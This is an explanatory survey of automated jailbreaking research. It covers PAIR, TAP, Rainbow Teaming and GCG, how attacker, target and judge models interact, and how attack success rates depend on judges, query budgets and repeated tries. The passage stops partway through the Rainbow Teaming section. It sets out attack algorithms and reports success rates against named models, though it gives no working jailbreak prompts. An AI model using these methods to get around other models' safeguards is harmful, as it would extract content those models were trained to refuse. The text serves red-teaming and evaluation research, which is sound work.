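# Language Models That Jailbreak Other Language Models: PAIR, TAP, Rainbow Teaming and the Change to Reasoning Models

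## How one language model tests another, and what reasoning changes

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find and repair its weaknesses, in order to protect its owner or the public. Automated red-teaming uses one language model to find inputs that make another break its safety rules. People first red-teamed language models by hand, and many still do, but since 2022 researchers have increasingly given this work to other models. The model that writes the attack is the attacker, the model under test is the target, and the model that scores the target's response is the judge. More recently, models in all three roles have begun to reason at length before they answer, which changes both the attacks and how researchers measure them.

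### Refusal training and the first model-written tests

After its main training run, a language model will continue almost any text, harmful or not. Developers then train it further to refuse some requests. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the two usual techniques as supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from curated example answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which it is rewarded for answers that people prefer. The resulting tendency to refuse can be inconsistent. For example, there is less safety data in some languages than in others, and attackers have exploited those gaps. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce content it was trained to refuse.

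Finding jailbreaks by hand is slow and expensive, and testers find only the attacks they think of. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew after users provoked it into sending racist and sexual messages to more than 50,000 followers. Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this one.

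They had a model write the tests. The target was a DeepMind chatbot with 280 billion parameters, built on a model called Gopher. Gopher also served as the attacker, using a one-line prompt to write half a million questions that might open a conversation. The chatbot replied, and a smaller classifier marked each reply as offensive or not. Only 3.7% of the replies were offensive, but that still came to 18,444 failures.

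The team then trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, with the classifier's score as the reward. The best version drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, but it became repetitive, and 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". Stronger attacks tended to be less varied, a trade-off that later methods have also had to deal with.

Human testers were still useful. Perez and colleagues noted that paid human adversaries wrote openly offensive questions 36% of the time, against 19% at most for the models, so the two groups were probing different weaknesses. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) report that automated search for jailbreaks finds unnatural-looking inputs that human testers often miss, while people devised some effective strategies that automated pipelines do not readily produce, such as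 spreading a request over several turns.

### The loop

In the 2022 experiments the attacker learned from its results in bulk, through retraining or through examples of earlier hits. Most later methods send feedback to the attacker after every attempt, as text:

1. A researcher sets a goal, meaning one specific behaviour that the target should refuse.
2. The attacker, whose instructions describe the goal, writes a prompt.
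3. The target responds to the prompt.
4. The judge scores the response.
5. If the score is too low, the prompt, the response and the score go back to the attacker, which writes a new prompt. The loop ends with a success or when the query budget, the number of prompts the attacker may send for one goal, runs out.

This is the outline of PAIR, which Chao, Robey and colleagues introduced in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023). The attacker keeps a record of everything it has tried, but the target receives each prompt in a new conversation, except in multi-turn attacks. The loop needs only black-box access, which means the attacker can send prompts and read answers but cannot see the target's weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone with an account can therefore test a commercial model this way.

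*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a different attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). GCG appends a string of tokens to a request. It uses gradients computed from the target model's weights to choose token swaps that make the target more likely to begin its reply by complying. GCG therefore needs access to those weights, although a string tuned on open models sometimes works on closed ones. In a comparison by Chao and colleagues, GCG used about 256,000 queries per goal.

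The judge steers the search and may also produce the final count of successes. If one judge does both, the attacker can learn which responses that judge scores wrongly. Panfilov and colleagues avoid this by using one judge to advise the attacker and a second, not used in the search, to score the responses afterwards.

### What an attack success rate depends on

The standard result of such an experiment is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test items on which the attack succeeds. The ASR depends on the attack and the target, but also heavily on the test items, the judge, the judge's threshold and the query budget.

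Most of the test items in this literature come from two benchmarks. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) contains 510 harmful behaviours, 400 text-only and 110 involving an image. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) contains 100 harmful behaviours in ten categories. It pairs each one with a harmless request on the same topic to detect defences that refuse everything.

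Some prompt collections are less careful. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) checked the ten "political activities" prompts in an earlier evaluation and found only one whose answer would clearly violate the policy in question. A high ASR on prompts like the other nine is not evidence that a model is unsafe.

HarmBench counts a clear attempt at the behaviour as a success, even an incompetent one, to separate whether a model complies from how skilled it is. Mazeika and colleagues also found that changing the number of tokens the target may generate could shift the attack success rate by up to 30% under the word-matching judges used in earlier work.

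Other judges ask for quality. The StrongREJECT rubric, a published scoring guide, gives a refusal zero and otherwise combines a specificity rating $s$ and a convincingness rating $c$, each from 1 to 5, into

$$z = \frac{s + c - 2}{8}.$$

With a threshold of "above 0.5", a response rated 3 on both scales fails because it scores exactly 0.5. One more point on either scale would make it pass, so a one-point disagreement about how convincing an answer is can decide whether an item counts as broken.

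Judges also make plain mistakes. The JailbreakBench team compared six of them with the majority vote of three human experts on 300 prompts and responses. The best, Llama-3-70B with a custom prompt, agreed with the experts 90.7% of the time. The worst, a rule that looks for stock refusal phrases, agreed 56% of the time and wrongly flagged 64.2% of the responses that the experts had passed as fine. Chouldechova and colleagues give the formula for what this does to a single-attempt ASR. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge catches and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts, then

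$$\text{expected ASR} = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

With $\alpha = 0$ and the phrase-matching rule's error rate, this formula gives an ASR of about 64% for a target that never complied. Using the same judge throughout does not fully solve the problem, because its error rates can differ between targets. In one of the paper's worked examples, two systems have a true success rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the measured rates are 60% and 46%.

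In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three small open models. Translating requests into languages with little training data succeeded 96.0% of the time when scored by phrase matching, but only 2.7% when scored by a model applying the StrongREJECT criteria. They read one target's responses and found that 31 of 50 had merely translated the request back into English, without refusing or giving a harmful answer.

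### Counting repeated tries

Most attacks get more than one try per item. Under best-of-N counting, an item counts as broken if any of N attempts succeeds. If each attempt is independent and succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

If an attack has a 5% chance of succeeding on each try, the chance that ten tries all fail is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, so the attack succeeds on about 40% of items. With twenty-five tries it succeeds on 72%, even though the attack itself hasn't improved.

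Real items differ in difficulty, though, and this slows the climb. Suppose that half the items fall 10% of the time and the other half never do. The average is still 5% per try, but the best-of-N figures are quite different:

| Tries per item | Every item at 5% | Half at 10%, half at 0% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 33% |
| 25 | 72% | 46% |
| 90 | 99% | 50% |

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found a milder version of this in jailbreaking data on 159 HarmBench prompts. For each prompt, the gap between the success rate and 100% shrank exponentially with the number of tries, as the formula predicts. Across the whole benchmark, the gap usually shrank much more slowly, as a power law, because a few prompts with a tiny chance of success per try kept failing long after the others had succeeded. A one-try ASR therefore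 can't be converted into a 25-try ASR without knowing how difficulty varies across the prompts.

The formula also assumes that attempts are independent. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that N attempts mean little unless they differ, which requires randomness in the prompt or in the target. In the attacker-target-judge loop, the attempts differ but are not independent, because each prompt builds on the last. Feedback may raise the odds of success as the loop goes on, or the attacker may get stuck on a bad idea. The formula is therefore more useful here as a baseline than as a prediction.

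Published comparisons have often lacked this baseline. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a 2023 paper that reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for GCG on the same model, but its own method got 392 responses per item and GCG got one. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent unmodified harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model with a reputation for caution, 50 times each at a setting that makes its output very random. At least one response passed the judge on 83% of items. In an earlier study, the best of 17 purpose-built jailbreaks scored 88% on that model with a similar number of tries and a slightly different judge. Some of the success credited to jailbreak methods may therefore come from repeated tries.

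### Static and adaptive attacks

A static attack replays fixed prompts, while an adaptive attack, like the loop, changes its prompts in response to the target's answers. The difference matters most when testing a defence, because a developer can train a model or filter to block a known list of prompts without making it much harder to break with new ones.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences. Some were against jailbreaks and others against prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow instructions from someone not entitled to give them, such as the author of a web page. Most of the defences originally had reported attack success rates near zero, but the team got above 90% against most of them by tuning its attacks to each defence with reinforcement learning, search and other methods. It also ran a competition with more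 than 500 human participants, who succeeded in every scenario. The team's standard for "adaptive" is stricter than the one above, because it regards an off-the-shelf attack loop on a small budget as a weak test even if the loop reacts to the target. A low ASR from such a loop is best read as a lower bound on what a determined attacker could do.

### Where reasoning enters the loop

A reasoning model, such as DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-OSS, is trained to write a long chain of thought before its final answer. The extra writing is a form of test-time compute, which is computation done while answering rather than during training, and it improves performance on many tasks.

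A target model that reasons can consider a request in its chain of thought before answering. An older chat model usually decides whether to refuse at about the point where its answer begins, but *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) notes that a reasoning model could decide anywhere along the chain. Some developers train the model to go over its safety policy in the chain before it replies. This plausibly helps against disguised requests, since the model has time to work out what the disguise is for. But a longer chain also gives an attacker more to interfere with, and researchers have found vulnerabilities specific to reasoning models.

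Testing a reasoning model requires deciding whether the judge should read the chain of thought as well as the final answer. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, describes a case in which Qwen3-8B set out detailed harmful strategies in its chain of thought and then refused in its final answer. A judge that reads only the answer records a refusal, while one that reads both records a failure. The right verdict depends on who can see the chain. If the developer hides it, the user receives only the refusal, but anyone running an open model can read the harmful text.

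*HarmThoughts* (2026) takes the second view and scores the reasoning itself, assigning one of 16 labels to each of 56,931 sentences from 1,018 chains of thought. An attack success rate against a reasoning model is hard to interpret unless the reader knows which text the judge saw.

The attacker can use a chain of thought too. PAIR's attacker already wrote a short assessment of what to improve alongside each new prompt, and only the prompt went to the target. A reasoning model can do the same at much greater length, comparing approaches and planning several turns ahead in text that the target never sees. A query budget counts only the prompts sent, so two attackers that each send 25 prompts use the same budget, even if one writes thousands of words of planning before every prompt and the other writes none.

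## PAIR and TAP: rewriting a prompt until the target gives in

Chao and colleagues released PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) in October 2023 and revised their results in July 2024. Until then, people mostly jailbroke models by writing persuasive prompts by hand or running an optimiser like GCG, which produces gibberish strings. PAIR uses a language model to write the persuasive prompts. TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) followed later in 2023 and turned PAIR's single line of attempts into a branching search. Both predate reasoning models, though researchers have since used them against reasoning models too.

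### How PAIR works

Chao and colleagues state the task as a search for a prompt $P$ such that

$$\text{JUDGE}(P, R) = 1, \qquad R \sim q_T(P),$$

where $q_T(P)$ is the probability distribution from which the target $T$ draws its response $R$. JUDGE returns 1 for a jailbreak and 0 for anything else. A single run of the search, which they call a stream, is the attacker-target-judge loop with this yes-or-no score. In each round the attacker reads its history $C$, which starts empty, and writes $P$. The target answers $P$ without seeing $C$, and the judge returns a score $S$. If $S = 1$, the stream ends and returns $P$. If $S = 0$, the program adds $P$, $R$ and $S$ to $C$ and starts another round, up to a maximum of $K$. Because the target never sees $C$, it has no way to notice that someone has just asked for the same thing in different words.

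Having the attacker write an assessment before each new prompt is a form of chain-of-thought prompting. The attackers were ordinary chat models, mainly Mistral's open model Mixtral 8x7B, so attackers were thinking in writing before reasoning models existed. The attacker's instructions also give it one of three broad strategies: role-play, logical appeal or an appeal to authority.

PAIR runs $N$ streams in parallel, each for up to $K$ rounds, with the strategies divided among them. It stops when any stream succeeds, so it makes at most $N \times K$ queries per goal. Chao and colleagues used $N = 30$ and $K = 3$, for a maximum of 90.

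They chose this configuration after trying streams up to 12 rounds deep. Jailbreaks were most likely to come on the first or second query, and returns diminished after that. Beyond 50 rounds the success rate fell because the attacker got stuck repeating itself. With $K = 3$, each stream writes its first prompt without feedback and can revise it only twice, so PAIR in its recommended form is fairly close to best-of-30 with a little feedback.

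The target ran at temperature 0, which makes its output close to deterministic, so the variety came from the attacker, which ran at temperature 1. The target also wrote only 150 tokens per response, roughly a hundred words, so the judge scored just the opening of an answer. That may be enough to show that the target complied, but it is weaker evidence of whether the rest of the answer would have been useful.

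### PAIR's results in 2023 and 2024

The main experiment used the 100 behaviours in JailbreakBench, with Mixtral as the attacker. The last column shows the average success rate of ten popular jailbreak templates that people had written and shared on a website.

| Target | PAIR success rate | Queries per success | Human templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 88% | 10.0 | 56% |
| Gemini-Pro | 73% | 23.5 | 17% |
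| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51% | 33.0 | 20% |
| GPT-4 (0125-preview) | 48% | 23.7 | 3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 4% | 56.0 | 0% |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 3% | 13.7 | 0% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | none | 0% |

Scores differ between targets by much more than the choice of attack method could explain. Chao and colleagues attributed the low scores on Llama-2 and the Claude models to extensive safety training, and suggested that jailbreaking these models might require hand-tuned instructions for the attacker model. The comparison with human templates is uneven because PAIR got up to 90 tries per behaviour, while the template figure is an average over single tries.

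"Queries per success" leaves out the failures, which use the most queries. On GPT-4, PAIR succeeded on 48 of 100 behaviours, after 23.7 queries on average. If the other 52 used the full budget of 90, the average over all 100 was about 58. The "twenty queries" in the paper's title better fits a smaller test in its appendix, where successes on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini took between 14.6 and 16.6 queries on average. That test used 50 behaviours from AdvBench, a set of harmful requests released with GCG.

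Even 58 queries is far fewer than the 256,000 GCG uses, over 500 iterations of 512 candidates each. GCG took 1.8 hours and 72 GB of graphics memory, while PAIR jailbroke Vicuna in 34 seconds on average for less than three cents.

PAIR was also more effective than GCG on JailbreakBench, where it succeeded 88% of the time against GCG's 56% on Vicuna, and 4% against 2% on Llama-2. But on the AdvBench behaviours, GCG broke Llama-2 54% of the time and PAIR only 10%. Mazeika and colleagues found a similar pattern in HarmBench, with 32.5% for GCG and 9.3% for PAIR on the same model. PAIR needed far less compute and worked on closed models, but on an open model with strict safety training, GCG's gradient search could still find jailbreaks that PAIR's persuasive prompts couldn't.

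### Which parts of PAIR mattered

Chao and colleagues also changed one part of the method at a time, always with Vicuna as the target. The success rate varied with the attacker. Mixtral reached 88%, Vicuna 78% and GPT-3.5 only 69%, even though GPT-3.5 was the most heavily developed of the three. They suggest that GPT-3.5's safety training interfered, and that open models are easier to hold to the required output format.

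Role-play alone found 82 jailbreaks, nearly as many as the 88 that all three strategies found together. Appeals to authority generally did worst on their own.

Removing the written assessment lowered the success rate from 93% to 87%, which Chao and colleagues take as a sign that chain-of-thought reasoning helps the search. But this six-point drop could easily be noise, because the standard method scored 88% in the main experiment with the same attacker and target, five points below the 93% here. Removing the worked examples from the attacker's instructions had a clearer effect, cutting the success rate to 76% and making the prompts more direct and less inventive.

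### Choosing a judge

The judge in PAIR decides when to stop as well as what counts as a success, so Chao and colleagues compared six candidates before picking one. They collected 100 prompts and responses, about half of them jailbreaks, and had three experts label each pair. The experts agreed with one another 95% of the time. Their majority vote served as the truth:

| Judge | Agreement with experts | False positives | False negatives |
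|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88% | 16% | 7% |
| Llama-13B classifier from a 2023 competition | 81% | 11% | 30% |
| Rule that looks for refusal phrases | 80% | 23% | 16% |
| Llama Guard | 76% | 7% | 47% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 74% | 7% | 51% |
| Fine-tuned BERT (a small, older model) | 66% | 4% | 74% |

GPT-4 agreed with the experts most often, but the team chose Llama Guard, a model that Meta trained to classify content as safe or unsafe. Their main reason was its low false positive rate. They would rather miss some jailbreaks, and so report lower success rates for every attack, than count harmless answers as jailbreaks. Llama Guard also has open weights, which lets other people reproduce the results exactly. (They describe its false positive rate as the lowest of the six. BERT's was in fact lower, but BERT missed three-quarters of the jailbreaks.)

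There is a further reason to care about false positives, which comes from the loop itself. If the judge wrongly rejects a real jailbreak, the search carries on and may find another one. If it wrongly accepts a harmless answer, the search ends there and the mistake goes into the results. A judge with an independent 7% chance of a false alarm on every response would raise at least one in 90 tries with probability

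$$1 - 0.93^{90} \approx 99.9\%,$$

so nearly every item would count as broken, whatever the target did.

But Claude 2.1 scored 0% even though it answered around 9,000 prompts, so Llama Guard can't have been flagging close to 7% of ordinary refusals. Its errors were presumably concentrated on ambiguous answers, such as those that discuss a harmful topic without providing what the attacker asked for. The inflation is therefore likely to be worst on targets that give many ambiguous answers, and the error rates from 100 labelled pairs can't be used to correct for it.

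### TAP: four steps and a tree

Robey (2024), one of PAIR's designers, presents it in his doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, as a general template for other attacks, including ones that use role-play or languages with little training data. TAP changes the search. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) starts from two faults observed when running PAIR. PAIR's parallel streams all start from the same empty history, so many of the opening prompts follow nearly identical strategies. Most of the attacker's prompts also drifted off topic. The target may answer such a prompt, but the answer has nothing to do with the goal, so the query is wasted.

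TAP keeps a tree of prompts, in which every prompt carries its own history of earlier attempts. Besides the attacker and the target there is an evaluator, a model that does two jobs: it checks whether a prompt still asks for the same thing as the goal, and it scores the target's responses from 1 to 10. Only a 10 counts as a jailbreak. Each round has four steps:

1. **Branch.** For each prompt at the tips of the tree, the attacker writes $b$ new variations, with an assessment before each one, as in PAIR.
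2. **Prune.** The evaluator deletes variations that have gone off topic, before the target sees them.
3. **Attack and assess.** The target answers the remaining prompts and the evaluator scores the answers. A 10 ends the search.
4. **Prune again.** If more than $w$ prompts remain, TAP keeps the $w$ with the highest scores and deletes the rest.

The search stops at a maximum depth $d$ if no attempt has succeeded. With $b = 1$ and no pruning, the four steps reduce to a single chain of attempts, each revising the last, which is one stream of PAIR. PAIR's recommended form runs several of these streams independently in parallel.

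Mehrotra and colleagues set $b = 4$, $w = 10$ and $d = 10$. They give the upper limit on queries as

$$w \times b \times d = 10 \times 4 \times 10 = 400.$$

The true maximum is a little lower because the tree starts with one prompt. The first round can use at most 4 queries and the second 16. After that, there are enough prompts to keep 10, so each later round can use 40. The exact sum in the paper has eleven terms, which gives $4 + 16 + 9 \times 40 = 380$. If the search stops after ten rounds, the maximum is 340.

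In practice TAP rarely came close to either figure, because the off-topic check deletes many prompts before they reach the target and most successful searches end early.

### TAP against PAIR

Mehrotra and colleagues ran both methods on 50 AdvBench behaviours, with Vicuna-13B as the attacker and GPT-4 as the evaluator and final judge. They also read the responses themselves, without knowing which method had produced them. The table gives the success rate according to GPT-4, with the mean number of queries in brackets, and the success rate according to the human readers.

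| Target | TAP | PAIR | TAP, human-judged | PAIR, human-judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 98% (11.8) | 94% (14.7) | 84% | 82% |
| GPT-4 (0613) | 90% (28.8) | 60% (39.6) | 74% | 60% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (1106) | 84% (22.5) | 44% (47.1) | 76% | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 94% (16.2) | 78% (40.3) | 88% | 62% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% (116.2) | 24% (55.0) | 42% | 22% |
| Llama-2-7B | 4% (66.4) | 0% (60.0) | 4% | 0% |

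In the headline result, on GPT-4, TAP succeeded on 90% of requests with 28.8 queries on average, and PAIR on 60% with 39.6. (The paper's introduction gives 37.7 queries for PAIR, but its results table lists that number under GPT-3.5.) TAP beat PAIR on every target. It also did better on 123 new behaviours that the team generated after the main experiments, by 89% to 60% on GPT-4. Because the new behaviours were variations on the old ones, this mostly shows that the team hadn't tuned TAP to the original 50 requests.

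With human judges, TAP's lead over PAIR falls from 30 percentage points to 14 on GPT-4 (seven behaviours out of 50) and from 40 to 18 on GPT-4 Turbo. Mehrotra and colleagues report that the GPT-4 judge had a false positive rate of 13% and never missed a jailbreak. The claim that it never missed one is hard to reconcile with their own results, since the human judges counted more PAIR successes on GPT-4 Turbo than the GPT-4 judge did.

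The query budgets weren't equal either. PAIR's limit was evidently 60, because it averaged exactly 60.0 queries against Llama-2, where it failed on every behaviour. TAP could in theory use up to 380. This probably mattered little on the GPT models, where TAP used fewer queries than PAIR overall. On Claude 3 Opus, TAP used more than twice as many queries as PAIR, so some of its lead there may come from having more tries.

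### Branching, pruning and the evaluator

To find out where the improvement came from, Mehrotra and colleagues removed one part at a time and attacked GPT-4 Turbo again:

| Version | Success rate | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|
| Full TAP | 84% | 22.5 |
| Without the off-topic check | 72% | 55.4 |
| Without branching | 48% | 33.1 |

Without branching, TAP's success rate was 48%, compared with PAIR's 44%, a difference of only two behaviours. So pruning alone added almost nothing to the success rate, and most of the gain depended on branching.

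To make up for the missing branches, however, the team restarted the version without branching 40 times per behaviour and counted a success if any restart worked. A failed behaviour must have gone through all 40 restarts, yet the averages imply fewer than two queries per restart, even though each search could run for ten rounds. Each search probably ended as soon as the evaluator deleted its only prompt as off topic. Branching may therefore help partly by keeping the search going, since at least one of four variations usually stays on topic.

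Removing the off-topic check multiplied the queries by about 2.5 (the paper says "nearly twice"). It also lowered the success rate, which is more surprising because the check only deletes prompts. Mehrotra and colleagues attribute this to the limit of ten. If a round produces many off-topic prompts, they can fill all ten places and exclude the prompts that were still on topic. When the previous prompt in a history had gone off topic, the chance that the next one would too rose to as much as 50%.

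The evaluator mattered more than either. With GPT-3.5 in place of GPT-4 as evaluator, and the same attacker and target, TAP's success rate on GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 4%. GPT-3.5 often labeled failed attempts as jailbreaks, which ended the search after 4.4 queries on average. A simple check for refusal phrases failed in the same way and also scored 4%. With Llama Guard as evaluator, a version of TAP without the off-topic check scored 26%. This is direct evidence that an evaluator's false positives can ruin an attack. They didn't inflate the success rate here because a separate judge did the final count. The result doesn't show whether improving an already good judge makes the attack stronger, which Panfilov and colleagues later tested.

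TAP seems to need only a reliable yes or no from the evaluator. When Mehrotra and colleagues replaced the 1-to-10 scale with a binary score, success went from 84% to 86%. With binary scoring, every prompt that survives a round has the same failing score, so the second pruning step keeps ten of them arbitrarily. This did not lower success on this one target, which suggests that TAP succeeds by trying many different on-topic prompts rather than by following rising scores towards a jailbreak.

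### Transfer to other models and defences

PAIR's prompts are in ordinary language, and many of them work on models other than the one they were written for. Chao and colleagues took the prompts that had broken GPT-4 and sent them unchanged to the other targets. They worked 71% of the time on Vicuna, 65% on GPT-3.5 and 44% on Gemini. Prompts that had broken Vicuna worked less often, with 52% on GPT-3.5, 27% on GPT-4 and 25% on Gemini. GCG strings tuned on Vicuna worked 57% of the time on GPT-3.5 but only 4% on GPT-4 and Gemini. Almost none of the PAIR prompts or GCG strings worked on Llama-2 or Claude.

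Chao and colleagues think PAIR's prompts transfer because they exploit weaknesses in how models handle meaning, which models trained on similar data share. It probably also matters which model the prompts were selected to break. A prompt that breaks GPT-4 is likely to break a weaker model, while Vicuna complied with prompts that a better-defended model would refuse.

Comparisons between methods need the same caution. Mehrotra and colleagues found that 23 of PAIR's 30 successful GPT-4 prompts also broke Vicuna, compared with 29 of TAP's 45. PAIR's rate is higher, although more of TAP's prompts transferred in total. They point out that PAIR may succeed only on goals that are easy on any model, which would make its prompts look more transferable than they are. Their count was also generous, because they asked the judge about each response ten times and counted a single yes as a success.

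Natural language also gets past defences designed for gibberish. A perplexity filter, which blocks text that a language model finds improbable, cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 56% to 3%, but PAIR's only from 88% to 81%. SmoothLLM, which randomly alters several copies of each prompt, reduced PAIR's to 39%. Chao and colleagues tested both defences by replaying prompts from an undefended model. An attacker that could see how the defended model responded might have done better.

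In one such test, Mazeika and colleagues trained Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, to resist GCG, and then let the attacks adapt to the trained model. GCG's success rate fell from 69.5% to 5.5%, but the training gave little protection against PAIR, which fell from 58.8% to 48.0%, or TAP, which fell from 66.5% to 60.8%. In Mehrotra and colleagues' tests, TAP still succeeded 84% of the time when Llama Guard blocked unsafe answers from GPT-4, while PAIR's success rate dropped to 39%.

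### Why PAIR has several different scores on GPT-4

PAIR scored 48% on GPT-4 in its designers' main experiment and 60% in the TAP paper. The two figures measure different things under the same name:

| | PAIR paper | TAP paper |
|---|---|---|
| Version of GPT-4 | 0125-preview | 0613 |
| Test items | 100 from JailbreakBench | 50 from AdvBench |
| Attacker | Mixtral 8x7B | Vicuna-13B |
| Judge | Llama Guard | GPT-4 |
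| Maximum queries | 90 | 60 (implied) |
| PAIR's success rate | 48% | 60% |

The choice of judge alone could explain a gap this large, since Llama Guard missed 47% of the jailbreaks in the labelled set and GPT-4 missed 7%. The test items probably contributed too. When Chao and colleagues used AdvBench behaviours and a Vicuna attacker themselves, they got 62%, close to the TAP paper's figure. Mehrotra and colleagues also mention randomness in the attacker and companies' changes to their models over time as causes.

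The query counts aren't comparable either. Chao and colleagues average over successes only, while Mehrotra and colleagues average over all behaviours. This is why PAIR seems to need 23.7 queries on GPT-4 in the first paper and 39.6 in the second, even though its success rate is higher in the second.

HarmBench is a cleaner comparison, because Mazeika and colleagues had no stake in either method and tested both with the same behaviours and classifiers. On GPT-4 (0613), the version used in the TAP paper, PAIR scored 39.3% and TAP 43.0%. Averaged over all the models in the study, the scores were 40.7% and 45.2%. TAP still led, but by four or five points instead of 30, and PAIR did slightly better on the Claude models. Sending GPT-4 the plain request with no attack succeeded about 21% of the time, so each method added around 20 points.

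In one HarmBench comparison, searching against the actual target gave no advantage. TAP prompts developed against a different model broke GPT-4 Turbo 58.5% of the time, while running TAP directly against GPT-4 Turbo succeeded 36.4% of the time. But TAP's overall lead over PAIR has held up elsewhere. Panfilov and colleagues found TAP the best of four attack methods in a much larger set of attacker-target pairs.

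### The same methods in 2026

The success rates above are out of date, as are nearly all the models. More recently, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested PAIR and TAP against Claude Opus 4.8, using thousands of harmful requests and an open attacker model with its refusals removed. PAIR succeeded on 7.66% of requests and TAP on 8.52%, though the two rates aren't strictly comparable because the PAIR run covered only part of the test set. Most successes still came in the first one or two steps, much as they had in 2023.

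Franco's figures also show how much a loop's own judge can overcount successes. A panel of five models reviewed every success that the in-loop scorer flagged, and at least four had to agree before it counted. The panel confirmed only 15.5% of PAIR's flagged successes on Opus 4.8, compared with 54.4% of TAP's. Since 333 PAIR successes were confirmed, the scorer must have flagged about 2,150 of the 4,346 attempts, and without the panel the reported success rate would have been roughly 49% instead of 7.66%. The same calculation for TAP gives about 16% instead of 8.52%.

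The number of tries is one plausible reason for the difference. Franco allowed PAIR up to 96 queries per request, in 8 streams of 12, while the TAP settings (three branches, a width of four and a depth of three) allowed about 24. One mistake by the scorer was enough to end the search, and PAIR's scorer had up to about four times as many chances to make one.

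## Rainbow Teaming: searching for many different attacks at once

PAIR and TAP work on one goal at a time. Somebody has to write each goal, so the human effort grows with the number of attacks wanted. Neither search rewards a prompt for differing from those already found, and the attacks tend to resemble one another. That is a problem for a developer who wants to know all the ways a model can fail or needs varied examples to train it on.

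Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) make variety part of the aim in *Rainbow Teaming*. Their method needs only a list of the kinds of attack to cover, not a list of goals, and it searches for a good example of every kind at once.

### Quality-diversity search

An ordinary optimiser looks for the single best solution. Quality-diversity search looks for the best solution of each kind. It needs a fitness function $f$, which scores a solution $x$, and a descriptor $d$, which assigns $x$ to a kind. For every kind $z$, the aim is to find

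$$x_z = \arg\max_{x\,:\,d(x)=z} f(x).$$

Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune published a simple algorithm for this, MAP-Elites, in 2015. It keeps a grid called the archive, with one cell for each kind of solution, and each cell holds at most one solution. The program takes a random solution from the archive, alters it, scores the result and works out which cell it belongs in. If that cell is empty or holds a lower-scoring solution, the program puts the new one there. A mediocre solution can therefore stay in the archive as long as it is the best of its kind.

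Keeping mediocre solutions is useful because they can lead to better ones elsewhere in the grid. Samvelyan and colleagues expected that a prompt effective for one type of harm would need only small changes to work for another. They call such prompts stepping stones.

### One iteration of Rainbow Teaming

The main safety experiments used ten risk categories, such as fraud, and ten attack styles, such as slang or role play, giving a grid of 100 cells. The grid below is a smaller, invented example. The number after each prompt is its fitness, the probability that Llama Guard assigns to the target's answer being unsafe.

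| | Style X | Style Y | Style Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic A | prompt 1 (0.9) | prompt 2 (0.6) | prompt 3 (0.8) |
| Topic B | prompt 4 (0.7) | prompt 5 (0.1) | prompt 6 (0.5) |

1. The program picks a parent at random from the archive, say prompt 1.
2. It picks a cell to improve, favouring cells with low fitness, say Topic B and Style Y.
3. The attacker, here called the mutator, rewrites prompt 1 to be about Topic B, then rewrites the result in Style Y. There is one rewrite for each feature of the grid.
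4. The program discards the new prompt if its wording is too close to its parent's.
5. The target answers the new prompt.
6. The judge compares this answer with the target's answer to prompt 5 and picks the more harmful one.
7. If the new answer wins, the new prompt replaces prompt 5. Prompt 1 stays where it was.

MAP-Elites finds the right cell after altering a solution, while Rainbow Teaming chooses the cell first. This stops the mutator from neglecting whole categories and directs effort to the cells that need it. The probability of choosing cell $z$, with fitness $F(z)$, follows

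$$p(z) \propto e^{-F(z)/t},$$

where Samvelyan and colleagues set $t$ to 0.1. (Their pseudocode prints the exponent without the minus sign, which would favour the strongest cells, but their text describes a bias towards the weakest.) In the invented grid, the program would choose prompt 5's cell about 3,000 times as often as prompt 1's, since $e^{8} \approx 3{,}000$.

Choosing the cell first also removes the need for a classifier to sort the prompts. But each prompt then gets the label of the chosen cell, even if the mutator did not follow the instruction.

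The filter in step 4 uses BLEU, which measures how many word sequences two texts share. It discarded about 24% of new prompts. Without the filter, the success rate on Llama 2 rose from 92% to 99%, but the overlap among prompts in the archive (Self-BLEU) rose from 0.42 to 0.79. The search had started reusing its most effective prompts across many cells, so a full grid doesn't guarantee 100 different attacks.

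### Why the judge compares pairs

Scoring each prompt would be simpler than comparing prompts, but any fixed scale has a maximum, and once a prompt reaches it, a better prompt can't score higher. A search that maximises a score will also find prompts that the scorer mistakenly rates too highly.

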